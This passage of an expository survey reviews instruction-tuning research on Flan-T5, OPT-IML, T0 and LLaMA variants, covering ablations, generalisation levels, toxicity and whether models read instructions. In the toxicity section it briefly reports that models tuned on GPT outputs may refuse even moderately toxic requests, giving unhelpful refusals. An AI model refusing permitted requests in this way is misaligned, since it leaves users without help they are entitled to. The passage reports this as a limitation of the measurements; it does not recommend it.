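The other rows of the ablation table test changes that took little effort to make. Mixing zero-shot and few-shot prompts in training improved results on both, although Longpre and colleagues had expected a trade-off, since a small model that practised one would have less practice with the other. Making just 5% of the training prompts few-shot noticeably improved zero-shot results, and any share from about 10% to 90% worked well. Without few-shot prompts, MMLU accuracy fell by 3 points in the zero-shot test and by almost 14 in the few-shot test. However, removing them raised the zero-shot reasoning score by 3 points.

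Input inversion means reversing a task, as some FLAN and T0 templates already did. The team extended it to dialogue, programming and reasoning data, with three inverted examples for every ten ordinary ones. An inverted programming example gives the code and asks what problem it solves. Removing inversion made no difference to zero-shot scores on trained tasks, but it lowered zero-shot MMLU accuracy by 8.6 points, a surprisingly large effect for data from such small sources. The exact size is somewhat uncertain because the paper reports a single score for each ablation, with no repeated runs.

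Balancing means choosing how much each source contributes. Removing it lowered the zero-shot MMLU score by about 5 points. But in the experiment that started with equally weighted sources, switching to the chosen weights raised MMLU accuracy by only 0.8 points, from 47.3 to 48.1. The benefit therefore depends heavily on how bad the alternative weights are. The team also used MMLU to rank the sources before choosing the weights, so it was not a fully independent test of the result.

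*The Flan Collection* trained the same 3-billion-parameter T5 on each collection and reported that Flan 2022 beat the earlier ones by 3 to 17 percentage points. The largest lead, 17.6 points, was on few-shot MMLU, but the older collections were designed mainly for zero-shot prompts. On zero-shot MMLU the lead was 4.2 points, and on zero-shot BBH the original FLAN data did better, by 28.1 to 26.2. Flan 2022 was the best overall, but much of its advantage came from training the model on more kinds of prompt.

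### A better starting point for a single task

Many developers need a model for only one task and have labelled data for it. Longpre and colleagues tested whether these developers should start from T5 or Flan-T5 by training each model on one dataset at a time for up to 100,000 steps. Flan-T5 learned faster and usually reached a higher score, both on datasets from its training mixture and on five outside it. When labelled data were scarce, Flan-T5 with no further training sometimes beat a fine-tuned T5.

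Two of the five new datasets, WANLI and MedNLI, test inference between sentences, a task Flan-T5 had already been trained on extensively with other data. The results are therefore better evidence of how the model handles new datasets than of how it handles new kinds of task. This hardly matters to a developer, since most practical tasks resemble something in a training mixture this broad. Instruction tuning also needs to be done only once, while the savings recur each time someone fine-tunes the model.

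### Did it serve real users?

OpenAI argued that customers mostly ask for open-ended writing, which academic datasets barely cover. Google responded with a test in which twenty people compared answers from Flan-PaLM and PaLM to requests that called for creativity, contextual reasoning and complex reasoning. They preferred Flan-PaLM nearly 80% of the time, The Decoder reported.

The result shows that training on academic tasks can make a model more pleasant to use, which was not obvious. But the comparison was only with PaLM, a base model. GPT-3 tuned on FLAN's data had also beaten plain GPT-3, and it still lost clearly to InstructGPT. Flan-PaLM could win 80% of comparisons with PaLM and still lose to a version of PaLM trained on human feedback. Longpre and colleagues found the result promising because human feedback is expensive and rarely public, but they left open how far a model could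 get without it.

In a harder test, Wang, Ivison and colleagues tuned LLaMA 13B on different datasets and had GPT-4 compare its answers to 805 open-ended instructions with those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model. Dolly and Open Assistant contain requests and answers that people wrote for these datasets, while ShareGPT contains conversations that users had with chatbots. The toxicity column gives the share of toxic outputs on ToxiGen, which prompts models to produce hateful text about different groups.

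| Tuning data | Average answer length in the data (tokens) | MMLU | Win rate (%) | Toxic outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.3 | – | 82.6 |
| Flan 2022 | 31 | 50.6 | 3.2 | 61.4 |
| Reasoning datasets | 53 | 44.2 | 6.0 | 43.9 |
| Dolly | 91 | 45.6 | 13.7 | 78.9 |
| Open Assistant | 213 | 43.3 | 58.1 | 5.2 |
| ShareGPT | 358 | 49.3 | 70.5 | 2.5 |

Flan data gave the best MMLU score in the table and the worst win rate. The low win rate is probably due partly to GPT-4's bias, as the judge, toward long answers, since win rates had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of different tokens in a model's answers. Human raters found a 65-billion-parameter model tuned only on human-written data (including Flan) acceptable more often than a 7-billion-parameter model whose data included ChatGPT and GPT-4 outputs, but GPT-4 gave the smaller model the higher win rate.

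Even so, length alone does not explain a win rate of 3.2%. Chia and colleagues asked Flan-T5 to assess the view that ethical concerns should not constrain scientific research. It replied with two sentences about the state's duty to protect the public, without discussing the arguments on either side. Across 200 writing prompts, with ChatGPT as the judge, Flan-T5's answers averaged 2.58 out of 5 for relevance, the lowest of five models. Flan-Alpaca, a T5 model tuned on instructions and answers generated by GPT-3, averaged 3.51, but it did worse than Flan-T5 on the problem-solving tests.

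Flan-T5 did much better when it only had to choose between two replies to a user. On a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it picked the better reply 76.7% of the time, compared with 52.5% for untuned T5 and 65.9% for Vicuna, a LLaMA model tuned on ShareGPT conversations. Training on academic tasks apparently taught it to recognise a good answer but not to write one, a difference that can't be detected by scoring models only on how they rank given options.

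The evidence on toxicity is more favourable, but it has the same limitation. Longpre and colleagues cite the Flan-PaLM study as a sign that instruction tuning can reduce measured bias. Tuning LLaMA 13B on Flan data reduced its toxic outputs from 82.6% to 61.4%, which still left most outputs toxic. Tuning it on Open Assistant or ShareGPT data reduced them to about 5% or less. Wang, Ivison and colleagues suspect that the models trained on GPT outputs had learned to refuse anything even moderately toxic, so the low figures may come with unhelpful refusals.

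*Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes a later shift towards instruction data in which language models or crowds of contributors wrote the requests and answers. Academic tasks remained useful in combination with other data. Wang, Ivison and colleagues trained LLaMA 13B on a mix of Flan, the reasoning datasets, and human-written and GPT-generated data. The model scored 49.3 on MMLU and 40.5 on GSM8K, and won 56.5% of the open-ended comparisons. Training on ShareGPT alone gave a higher win rate but a score of only 27.0 on GSM8K.

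## OPT-IML and three levels of generalisation

With a training mixture as broad as Flan's, it is hard to find a test that is clearly unlike the training data. Meta's OPT-IML study, from December 2022, addressed this by testing three levels of generalisation. Iyer and colleagues tuned OPT, Meta's family of GPT-style models, and tested it on new examples of trained tasks, on withheld datasets from trained task categories, and on task categories withheld entirely. They ran most of their experiments on the 30-billion-parameter OPT and used the results to choose a recipe for the final models, which had 30 billion and 175 billion parameters.

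### Eight collections, divided three ways

Iyer and colleagues combined eight existing collections into a set of 1,991 tasks in more than 100 categories. *Super-NaturalInstructions* supplied 1,613 tasks, PromptSource 280, CrossFit 159 and FLAN 70. The other four collections were much smaller and included 14 datasets with written reasoning, as well as questions about databases. These counts add up to more than 1,991 because the collections overlap.

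The validation tasks, which the team used to compare training choices, fell into three groups:

- Fully held out: cause and effect, grammar correction, stereotype detection and word analogies.
- Partly held out: new datasets of reading questions, news summaries, toxic comments and written reasoning, plus MMLU.
- Trained: new examples from a reading dataset, a dialogue dataset and a news-summary dataset in the training mixture.

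The team made these boundaries stricter by searching for runs of 13 tokens shared between training and test tasks. If an overlap could give a model an unfair advantage, they removed one of the two tasks. They kept pairs that drew on the same broad source, such as Wikipedia, but had unrelated answers.

The validation set had only 35 tasks, with at most 250 prompts from each, and all the word analogies came from one dataset. Small differences between training choices are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another.

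### More tasks and more categories

To measure the effect of the number of tasks, Iyer and colleagues trained on random sets of 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 tasks, and on 1,531 tasks. Each set included the smaller sets and the three trained datasets. The table gives the average category score at each level of generalisation, and these averages mix Rouge-L with accuracy. The summarisation tasks have only zero-shot scores, so the zero-shot and five-shot columns for the last two levels cover slightly different tests.

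| Training tasks | Fully held out, zero-shot | Fully held out, five-shot | Partly held out, zero-shot | Partly held out, five-shot | Trained, zero-shot | Trained, five-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 34.4 | 61.3 | 14.9 | 31.3 | 44.0 | 49.1 |
| 64 | 40.0 | 65.3 | 21.1 | 34.7 | 45.1 | 50.2 |
| 256 | 46.1 | 70.5 | 26.9 | 31.4 | 44.4 | 49.8 |
| 1,024 | 53.5 | 72.7 | 37.1 | 44.2 | 44.9 | 50.8 |
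| 1,531 | 54.5 | 70.7 | 37.3 | 44.8 | 44.2 | 48.9 |

Scores on both kinds of held-out task rose a lot, while scores on trained tasks stayed flat. Each fourfold increase in the number of training tasks added about 6 or 7 points to zero-shot scores on fully held-out tasks. This is close to the logarithmic growth that Wang and colleagues found with *Super-NaturalInstructions* alone. The flat scores on trained tasks suggest that a 30-billion-parameter model can learn 1,500 tasks without getting noticeably worse at any small group of them.

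Much of the zero-shot gain seems to come from learning what kind of answer to give. With 16 training tasks, the model scored 17.1 on cause and effect without examples and 50.3 with five. With 1,024 tasks, it scored 55.3 and 59.7. The extra tasks added 38 points without examples and 9 points with five examples, which already showed the model the format.

Adding whole categories gave less clear results. Iyer and colleagues started with the four largest categories and increased the number to 16, 64 and 93. The overall zero-shot average rose from 42.2 to 44.7, while the five-shot average fell from 56.9 to 56.0. Between 4 and 93 categories, zero-shot scores rose from 65.6 to 85.4 on grammar correction but fell from 32.5 to 13.5 on word analogies. The first four categories already contained 673 tasks, so the experiment provides little evidence about training on very few kinds of task.

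### Proportions, pretraining text and reasoning data

Sampling from the tasks without correcting for the size of the collections would have drawn 71% of the training examples from *Super-NaturalInstructions* and only 5% from FLAN. Each collection has its own format, so this could have biased the model towards one style of prompt. The team settled on 45% PromptSource, 25% *Super-NaturalInstructions* and 20% FLAN, with the rest from the four smaller task collections. Compared with the original proportions, this raised zero-shot accuracy on COPA in FLAN's format from 79.2% to 88.8%. But the five-shot score for written reasoning fell from 23.4 to 13.1, so no mixture was best for everything. Dropping the four smaller collections gave the worst model, although they made up only a tenth of the chosen mixture.

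The team also tried mixing in ordinary pretraining text, which made training more stable. A 5% share raised the five-shot average from 57.6 to 59.4 and lowered the zero-shot average from 46.0 to 45.5. A 50% share lowered both averages. OpenAI had added pretraining text to InstructGPT's training to limit the loss of existing abilities, but the small changes here don't show whether the added text did the same for OPT.

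Reasoning data had a much larger effect. When Iyer and colleagues devoted 1% of the mixture to examples with written reasoning, the average Rouge-L score on two held-out reasoning datasets rose from 12.2 to 31.6. The zero-shot score rose most, from 2.4 to 31.3, while the five-shot score rose from 22.0 to 32.0. Without reasoning data, the tuned model apparently gave only short answers unless the prompt included examples of longer ones. Raising the share to 2% or 4% brought no further gain on these datasets.

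The higher Rouge-L score shows that the model wrote explanations, not that it reached more correct answers. MMLU accuracy hardly changed (40.9% to 40.6% zero-shot). Still, the finding agrees with the Flan experiments, in which models stopped writing out their reasoning if the training data never required it.

### Dialogue data, worked examples and lost formats

Two other additions seemed to do harm, and Iyer and colleagues traced both to the same problem. The first was a set of about 320,000 dialogues, which they hoped would make the model more conversational. The model learned to predict each dialogue in full, with no instruction. When these dialogues made up only 0.5% of the mixture, the zero-shot average fell from 46.0 to 44.8. Stereotype detection fell from 58.9 to 51.9 and word analogies from 17.2 to 10.4.

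When the team read the outputs, they found that the model had become worse at answering in the required form, such as a single word or a pair of phrases copied from the input. They point out that a lower score on stereotype detection therefore does not mean the model is more biased.

However, the size of the harm is uncertain. In the team's earlier experiment with nine caps on dataset size, zero-shot stereotype detection ranged from 47.9 to 60.2 with no clear trend, and word analogies ranged from 8.8 to 17.2. Both scores after adding dialogue data fall within these ranges. The baseline also had the highest word-analogy score of the nine, so some of the fall may be due to chance.

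The second addition was worked examples. The team placed up to five before some training questions to teach the model to use examples in a prompt. But the five-shot average fell from 56.0 to 51.6 when about 7% of training prompts contained examples, and to 53.8 when about a third did. At about 7%, five-shot scores fell from 55.9 to 36.5 on word analogies and from 18.3 to 3.3 on written reasoning. The models gave short answers even when the examples in the prompt contained full reasoning.

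The cause was mostly that the model had overfitted to the separator between examples, which in training was always three line breaks. When the team used two line breaks in the test, all the versions trained with worked examples beat the baseline, with five-shot averages of 50.9 to 52.0 against 49.3. (These averages are lower because they include summarisation.) Word analogies recovered almost completely, but written reasoning mostly did not.

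This largely removes an apparent conflict with Longpre and colleagues, who found that mixing few-shot prompts into the training data helped T5 whether or not the test prompt included examples. Their templates varied the separators. Iyer and colleagues suggest randomising separators to fix the problem, but they trained their final models without worked examples or dialogue data.

### The final models

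The final OPT-IML models were trained on about 2 billion tokens, eight times as many as FLAN used but only 0.6% of the number used to pretrain OPT. Tuning the larger model took three days on 128 Nvidia A100 chips. The table gives average accuracy on 14 standard datasets, none in the training data, with one GPT-3-style prompt for each.

| Model | Zero-shot, before tuning | Zero-shot, after | 32-shot, before | 32-shot, after |
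|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 54.4 | 56.9 | 54.3 | 54.0 |
| 30 billion | 59.2 | 66.3 | 60.5 | 64.4 |
| 175 billion | 61.4 | 68.2 | 69.9 | 70.3 |

Average zero-shot accuracy rose by about 7 points in both larger models. At 30 billion parameters, more than 90% of the total gain came from the inference datasets CB and RTE and the pronoun dataset WSC. All three belong to fully held-out categories, so the model did generalise, but much more narrowly than one would assume from the average. Scores on StoryCloze, PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and Winogrande didn't improve.

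With 32 worked examples, tuning raised the 175-billion-parameter model's average by only 0.4 points. The 30-billion-parameter model's average rose more, but only because of CB, where tuning raised its score from 5.7% to 78.6%. Without CB, tuning lowered the smaller model's average by 1.3 points and raised the larger model's by 1.7.

Tuning sharply lowered some scores, including those on MultiWoZ, which tests whether a model can keep a structured record of what a customer has asked for in a conversation. With five examples in the prompt, the 30-billion-parameter model's Rouge-L score fell from 87.6 to 40.0, and the 175-billion-parameter model's from 79.9 to 59.0. Iyer and colleagues do not explain the drop. A likely reason is that the task depends on copying an unusual format from the examples, and the final models were not tuned on prompts that contained examples.

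Tuning did help with some structured data. On DART, a held-out task of turning database entries into text, it raised the smaller model's zero-shot score from 14.4 to 43.0. With five examples, the gain was under 4 points.

OPT-IML was more flexible than some models trained in a single format. On RTE, T0's accuracy fell from 80.2% with no examples in the prompt to 47.3% with five, while the larger OPT-IML's rose from 73.4% to 82.7%. Neither model had trained with examples in the prompt, so part of the difference may come from OPT's GPT-style architecture. Tk-Instruct had trained with exactly two examples per prompt. On three categories from *Super-NaturalInstructions*, it scored 65.3 with two examples and 58.4 with five. OPT-IML scored 53.6 and 53.0, so it was steadier but worse in both settings.

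### Why more wordings meant larger gains

The gains were much larger when Iyer and colleagues averaged over many templates. On the 15 datasets they took from FLAN's tests, zero-shot accuracy rose from 39.2% to 60.9% at 30 billion parameters and from 40.6% to 65.7% at 175 billion. Those datasets partly overlap with the 14 above. Averages over seven of the shared datasets (both parts of ARC, OpenBookQA, BoolQ, CB, RTE and Winogrande) allow a direct comparison of the prompts.

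| Model | Prompts | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | One GPT-3 prompt per dataset | 54.9 | 65.9 |
| 30 billion | Average over FLAN's templates | 41.1 | 70.1 |
| 175 billion | One GPT-3 prompt per dataset | 58.6 | 68.4 |
| 175 billion | Average over FLAN's templates | 43.4 | 74.4 |

Tuning therefore added about 10 or 30 points, depending on the prompts. Most of the difference comes from the untuned models, which did far worse with FLAN's templates. Wang, Roberts and colleagues observe that GPT-3's prompts tend to rephrase a task as text to continue instead of explaining it, and continuing text is what an untuned model does best.

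An average over many wordings also includes prompts that work poorly for the base model. Suppose an untuned model scores 70% with one engineered prompt and 40% with each of nine ordinary ones, and tuning brings all ten to 72%. The gain is 2 points on the engineered prompt and 29 points on the average over all ten. The 2-point gain is closer to how much better the model gets at the task itself, while the 29-point gain also includes the benefit of no longer needing to search for a good prompt.

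Iyer and colleagues describe this second benefit as robustness. It is a real improvement for ordinary users, who won't engineer their prompts. But the FLAN test makes the tuned models look somewhat better than they are, because they had trained on other datasets with templates in the same style. They even did better with FLAN's templates than with GPT-3's prompts, probably in part because FLAN's templates list the possible answers.

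Because of the choice of prompts, OPT-IML's gain also can't be compared with FLAN's. On the same 15 datasets, FLAN improved on its base model by about 10 points, and the larger OPT-IML improved on OPT by 25. But FLAN's base model was tested with the GPT-3 prompts, while OPT was tested with FLAN's templates.

### Do small models benefit?

Wei and colleagues had found that instruction tuning made versions of FLAN with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks, and suggested that learning the training tasks used up the models' capacity. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching text, still presents both the finding and the explanation.

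Iyer and colleagues write that their experiments do not show such a threshold, because OPT improved by more than 20 points on FLAN's tests at both 30 billion and 175 billion parameters. Those models are too large to test a claim about 8 billion and below, so the 1.3-billion-parameter version is more relevant. Its zero-shot average on the 14 standard datasets rose by 2.5 points, but the whole gain came from CB and RTE, and the other 12 datasets fell by an average of 0.2 points. When the team trained a model of this size on all 1,991 tasks, its MMLU accuracy rose from 23.5% to 34.9% zero-shot and from 25.9% to 29.5% with five examples. Its BBH score fell slightly, from 27.9 to 26.5. Tuning therefore helped this small model on some unseen tasks and did little on others, but did not cause general harm.

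T0 had already gained 19 points on held-out tasks at 11 billion parameters, and Flan-T5 had doubled its MMLU score at 3 billion. But both start from T5, which has an encoder as well as a decoder, while FLAN has only a decoder. This difference could in principle explain why instruction tuning didn't harm them.

A later experiment at Google DeepMind makes that explanation unlikely. In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) pretrained both kinds of model at five sizes on the same text and tuned them all on the Flan Collection. The table gives the average zero-shot score on 13 tests.

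| Parameters | Decoder only, before | Decoder only, after | Encoder-decoder, before | Encoder-decoder, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 21.1 | 30.0 | 18.1 | 31.2 |
| 1 billion | 24.4 | 43.7 | 18.8 | 48.6 |
| 2 billion | 26.3 | 53.8 | 19.4 | 50.2 |
| 4 billion | 28.1 | 54.6 | 19.4 | 55.6 |
| 8 billion | 31.1 | 58.3 | 20.0 | 59.7 |

Both kinds of model improved at every size, including the sizes at which FLAN got worse. This evidence is limited because the 13 tests mix unseen tasks such as MMLU with datasets from the training mixture, where even FLAN's small versions had improved. Zhang and colleagues also report the best result for each tuned model, which makes tuning look slightly better than it would for a fixed amount of training.

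These results show that small models can benefit from instruction tuning on unseen tasks, so the harm to FLAN's small versions was not a general effect of size. The cause is still unclear. FLAN was trained on far fewer tasks than OPT-IML or Flan-T5, and its ordinary zero-shot training prompts contained no worked examples. The evaluation prompts may also have contributed. If the small untuned models were tested with GPT-3's prompts and the tuned ones with FLAN's templates, the comparison would have favoured the untuned models, as it does for OPT.

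Small models may still generalise less far beyond their training. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) compares untuned and tuned versions of Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 on GSM8K and on chained pairs of its mathematics problems. In the small models, tuning raised scores on the familiar GSM8K test much more than on the chained pairs. The larger models didn't show this pattern, even with similar training data.

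Instruction tuning can also let a smaller model beat a larger untuned one, but the result depends on how many examples the prompt includes. On the 14 standard datasets, the tuned 30-billion-parameter model scored 66.3 without examples, compared with 61.4 for the untuned 175-billion-parameter model. With 32 examples, the tuned model scored 64.4 and the untuned model scored 69.9.

### Why OPT-IML-Max trailed Flan-T5

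Meta trained a second version, OPT-IML-Max, for comparison with Google's models. It was trained on all of the roughly 2,000 tasks, while OPT-IML was trained on about 1,500, according to the model card for Facebook's *opt-iml-max-1.3b*. The table gives the results Iyer and colleagues report, with five examples for MMLU, three for BBH and five for RAFT, a set of practical text-classification tasks.

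| Model | Parameters | MMLU | BBH | RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 175 billion | 34.2 | 30.2 | 63.2 |
| OPT-IML-Max | 175 billion | 47.1 | 35.7 | 79.3 |
| T5 | 11 billion | 25.9 | 29.5 | – |
| Flan-T5 | 11 billion | 54.9 | 45.3 | 79.5 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 55.1 | 37.4 | – |
| Flan-PaLM | 62 billion | 59.6 | 47.5 | – |

Although OPT-IML-Max has 16 times as many parameters as Flan-T5, it only matched Flan-T5 on RAFT and trailed it by almost 8 points on MMLU and 10 on BBH. The choice of training tasks is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap, because Longpre and colleagues estimate that the Flan Collection contains about 94% of OPT-IML's tasks and that OPT-IML's collection contains nearly all of Flan's.

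The two teams differed more in how they presented those tasks. Longpre and colleagues suspect that templates and the mixing of prompt types made the largest difference. Flan's templates varied the position of the instruction, the separators and the layout of answer options. Flan also trained with worked examples and inverted tasks. Longpre and colleagues list both among OPT-IML's methods, but Iyer and colleagues left out worked examples and removed the inverted templates from the FLAN and PromptSource collections. OPT-IML still had some practice with inverted tasks, because some tasks in *Super-NaturalInstructions* asked the model to write a question for a given answer.

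The missing worked examples probably explain part of the gap. OPT-IML-Max did worse on MMLU with five examples than with none (47.1 against 49.1), while Flan-T5 did slightly better (54.9 against 53.7). The gap is therefore 7.8 points with five examples and 4.6 with none. Iyer and colleagues report that training with worked examples improved MMLU and BBH by 2–3%, much less than the full gap.

The base models differed too. Iyer and colleagues note that T5 was pretrained on a trillion tokens, while OPT's pretraining data had 180 billion unique tokens. The 2 billion tokens used for tuning were 0.6% of OPT's pretraining budget, which implies a budget of about 330 billion tokens, or about a third of T5's. OPT therefore seems to have been trained on some of its text more than once. MMLU tests a lot of factual knowledge, so the amount and quality of pretraining text should matter. The 62-billion-parameter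 version of PaLM, which was pretrained on 800 billion tokens, beat OPT-IML-Max on MMLU by 8 points without any instruction tuning.

T5's low score before tuning does not rule this out, because a model can have learned an answer and still be unable to respond to the prompt. At 8 billion parameters in the DeepMind experiment, for example, the encoder-decoder model scored 11 points below the decoder-only model before tuning and slightly above it afterwards.

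That experiment also suggests that architecture alone explains little of the gap. When prompts contained no examples, the tuned encoder-decoder models scored higher at four of the five sizes, but by less than 2 points at 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Letting the 8-billion-parameter decoder use the tokens on both sides of each input token raised its score from 58.3 to 63.0, above the encoder-decoder's 59.7. *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (2025) found a larger encoder-decoder advantage, about 7% after instruction tuning, when the two kinds of model needed similar compute to run. But its encoder-decoder had a 2-billion-parameter encoder in addition to a decoder of the same size, while the decoder-only model had just the decoder. Flan-T5 had no such size advantage over OPT-IML-Max.

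Another comparison from Longpre and colleagues suggests that the base model matters. They tuned the 3-billion-parameter T5 on the Public Pool of Prompts, without Flan's other data and methods, and it scored 46.1 on zero-shot MMLU. OPT-IML-Max scored 46.3 with 30 billion parameters, ten times as many. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of T5's architecture from that of its pretraining data, and the two tuning mixtures differed. Tuning OPT on the Flan Collection would be a cleaner test, but neither team reports having tried it.

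## What instruction-tuned models learn from instructions

FLAN, T0, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML all did better on unseen tasks after tuning, but the higher scores do not show what the models learned. Three common explanations predict different results when researchers alter the instructions or the training data.

| Explanation | What tuning teaches the model | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | To use the instruction as a description of the task | A misleading instruction should hurt, and a reworded one should not |
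| Format | What kind of answer the task calls for | A list of permitted answers should help almost as much as a full instruction |
| Elicitation | To use abilities from pretraining when asked | A little training should be enough, and its content should matter little |

These explanations can all be partly true. For example, a model might have learned to read instructions during pretraining and need tuning only to start answering them. The difference matters most for unusual requests, where a model that has mostly learned formats may give the right kind of answer but to a question the user didn't ask.

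### Misleading instructions

The most direct way to test whether a model reads its instructions is to give it the wrong one. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) wrote more than 30 templates for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They tested the templates mainly on RTE, where guessing is about 50% accurate. Some templates were proper instructions, such as "Are we justified in saying that" before the second sentence. Others were moderately misleading ("Can that be paraphrased as"), extremely misleading (a question about whether the text is sports news) or irrelevant (a remark about boiling bonito flakes for too long). A few contained only the two sentences.

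A model that obeyed the paraphrase template would do badly on RTE. One author hand-labelled 30 RTE examples and found that the second sentence followed from the first in 17, but only one pair was a paraphrase. A model that answered the paraphrase question correctly every time would therefore give the right answer about inference on just 14 of the 30.

T0 had not been trained on any inference dataset, and its zero-shot results depended on its size and training data. The 3-billion-parameter version did about as well with misleading or irrelevant templates as with proper ones. The 11-billion-parameter version did worse with irrelevant and extremely misleading templates, but not with moderately misleading ones. T0++, which is the same size but was trained on 16 more datasets, did better with proper instructions than with any other kind. Broader tuning therefore seems to have made the model more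 sensitive to the meaning of its instructions.

Even so, T0++ did suspiciously well with some bad instructions. It scored 78% with a template for judging whether the text was grammatical, the same as with a proper instruction. All the sentences are grammatical, so a model that followed the template would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. T0++ scored 72% when a complaint about Middle English inflections replaced the instruction.

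Most of the other models were close to chance without examples, so Webson and Pavlick gave them up to 256 labelled examples. Irrelevant templates then worked about as well as proper ones, even for GPT-3. This is weaker evidence that the models don't use the instructions, because the labelled examples also show what the task is.

The answer words mattered much more than the instruction. When ALBERT, a small model (235 million parameters), had to answer "no" if a sentence followed from the premise and "yes" if it did not, its median accuracy after 32 examples was 22 points lower than with the usual answers. Models often did better with misleading instructions and "yes" and "no" as answers than with proper instructions and "cat" and "dog".

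These results show that the models did not use instructions as a person would, but they did not ignore the prompts either, since they did much worse when the template had no text. T0 probably succeeded with bad instructions because two sentences and a choice between "yes" and "no" already suggest the task. T0 had trained on paraphrase datasets with much the same layout.

### Definitions reduced to a list of answers

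In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) altered the instructions during training as well as testing. They tuned a 770-million-parameter T5 on *Super-NaturalInstructions*. For classification tasks, they replaced the full task definition with a list of the permitted labels, and for other tasks they removed it. Models trained and tested this way did almost as well as models given the full definitions.

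Models trained on worked examples with wrong answers in the right format performed as well as models trained on correct examples when they had up to 50 training items per task, but slightly worse with 200. Wrong examples in the test prompts, however, lowered every model's scores.

To see how much of the gain came from format alone, Kung and Peng calculated the score for guessing at random among the permitted labels.

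| Method | Answers that are permitted labels (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned T5 | 27 | 12.8 |
| Random permitted label | 100 | 42.6 |
| T5 tuned on one item per task | 97 | 43 |

Accuracy among permitted answers (the last column divided by the one before it) is about 47% for untuned T5 and 44% for the tuned model. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions differ, but this small amount of tuning seems to have taught the model which words to choose from and nothing about which one was right.

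Format also explains part of T0's poor result on *Super-NaturalInstructions*, where it scored barely higher than untuned T5. Only 65% of T0's answers to the classification tasks were permitted labels. When Kung and Peng restricted its output to those labels, its accuracy rose from 34% to 51%. OPT-IML's lower scores after training on dialogue had a similar cause.

However, there is good evidence that models learn more than format from instructions. With 200 training items per task, the tuned T5 reached 52%, well above guessing. Kung and Peng's own tests of larger models, with 7 billion parameters, also suggest this. Alpaca, in the table below, is a version of LLaMA tuned on 52,000 machine-generated requests and answers.

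| Model | Definition in the test | Classification (% correct) | Free-form answers (Rouge-L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, untuned | Full | 4.4 | 14.3 |
| LLaMA, tuned with full definitions | Full | 59.2 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA, tuned with reduced definitions | Reduced | 56.6 | 45.8 |
| Alpaca | Full | 45.1 | 44.4 |
| Alpaca | Reduced | 41.7 | 34.8 |

Tuned LLaMA scored about 17 points above random guessing on classification. Its score also more than tripled on free-form tasks, which have no list of labels to guess from. Alpaca scored almost 10 points lower on free-form tasks without the definitions, so it was evidently using them.

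The prompts in these experiments also contained one or two worked examples, which were correct in the tests of reduced definitions. A model can infer the task from those examples, so the results show that a definition adds little when examples are present, not that models can't use a definition on its own. In FLAN's test without examples, which is more relevant to that question, the model trained without instructions did far worse than the one trained with them.

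### New instructions for familiar kinds of task

If a model reads instructions, it should handle wordings it has not seen. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, asked 36 graduate students in language processing to write instructions for tasks from MMLU and BIG-bench. They compared the resulting 319 instructions with ones from each model's training data that suited the same kind of task. The table gives average accuracy when prompts contained no worked examples.

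| Model | Instructions from training | New instructions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion | 57.3 | 54.2 | −3.1 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 61.4 | 59.2 | −2.2 |
| T0++, 11 billion | 52.6 | 49.8 | −2.8 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 44.1 | 38.5 | −5.6 |
| Alpaca, 13 billion | 49.1 | 43.9 | −5.2 |

Sun and colleagues report an average drop of more than five points, but the drops in their full results average 3.8. The drops also vary widely. On MMLU, no model lost more than 2.2 points, probably because the new instructions for its multiple-choice questions resembled the old ones. On BIG-bench tasks with several categories to choose from, the smaller Alpaca fell from 32.1% to 16.4%. T0++, which had trained on unusually varied prompts, changed by less than a point on three of the four groups of tasks but lost 11 points on yes-or-no questions.

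Scores also varied more between wordings. On BIG-bench's question-answering tasks, the standard deviation for the larger Flan-T5 rose from 1.8 points with familiar instructions to 8.5 with new ones. A user who writes one instruction may therefore see a much larger drop than the average, or no drop at all.

Sun and colleagues took the option with the highest probability as the model's choice, so these drops are not simply failures to write a permitted answer. But another of their tests supports the format explanation. On seven BIG-bench datasets, the larger Flan-T5 did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a new instruction for the right one. The wrong instruction specified the same form of answer, which apparently helped more than an accurate description of the task.

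Larger versions of Flan-T5, up to 11 billion parameters, were no less sensitive than smaller ones. A worked example in the prompt helped slightly.

Sun and colleagues propose a remedy based on prompt tuning, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. They had GPT-4 paraphrase the instructions for about 1,000 training items. They then added a term to the usual supervised loss that penalizes differences between the model's output probabilities under the original instruction and under a paraphrase. On BIG-bench tasks with new instructions, the method raised the accuracy of the smaller Flan-T5 from 51.9% to 53.7% and that of the smaller Alpaca from 42.9% to 46.6%. It closed about two-fifths of the accuracy gap between new and familiar instructions for Flan-T5 and about four-fifths for Alpaca.

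Simply training on more wordings did not work. Fine-tuning all the parameters on the same paraphrases lowered Flan-T5's score to 42.3% and Alpaca's to 42.1%.

### Sensitivity to wording in newer models

In more recent tests, rewording usually changes a model's total score only a little but can change many of its individual answers. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and six sizes of Qwen3, on factual and mathematical questions. They paraphrased the questions, so their results cover sensitivity to wording in general, not only to the wording of instructions. The models gave open-ended answers, generated without random sampling.

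In most cases, average accuracy changed by 0 to 5 points. GPT-4.1 fell from 38.3% to 37.4% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and from 94.0% to 89.7% on school mathematics. Larger models were not clearly steadier, since accuracy on school mathematics fell by 4.4 points for the smallest Qwen3 model and 5.4 for the largest.

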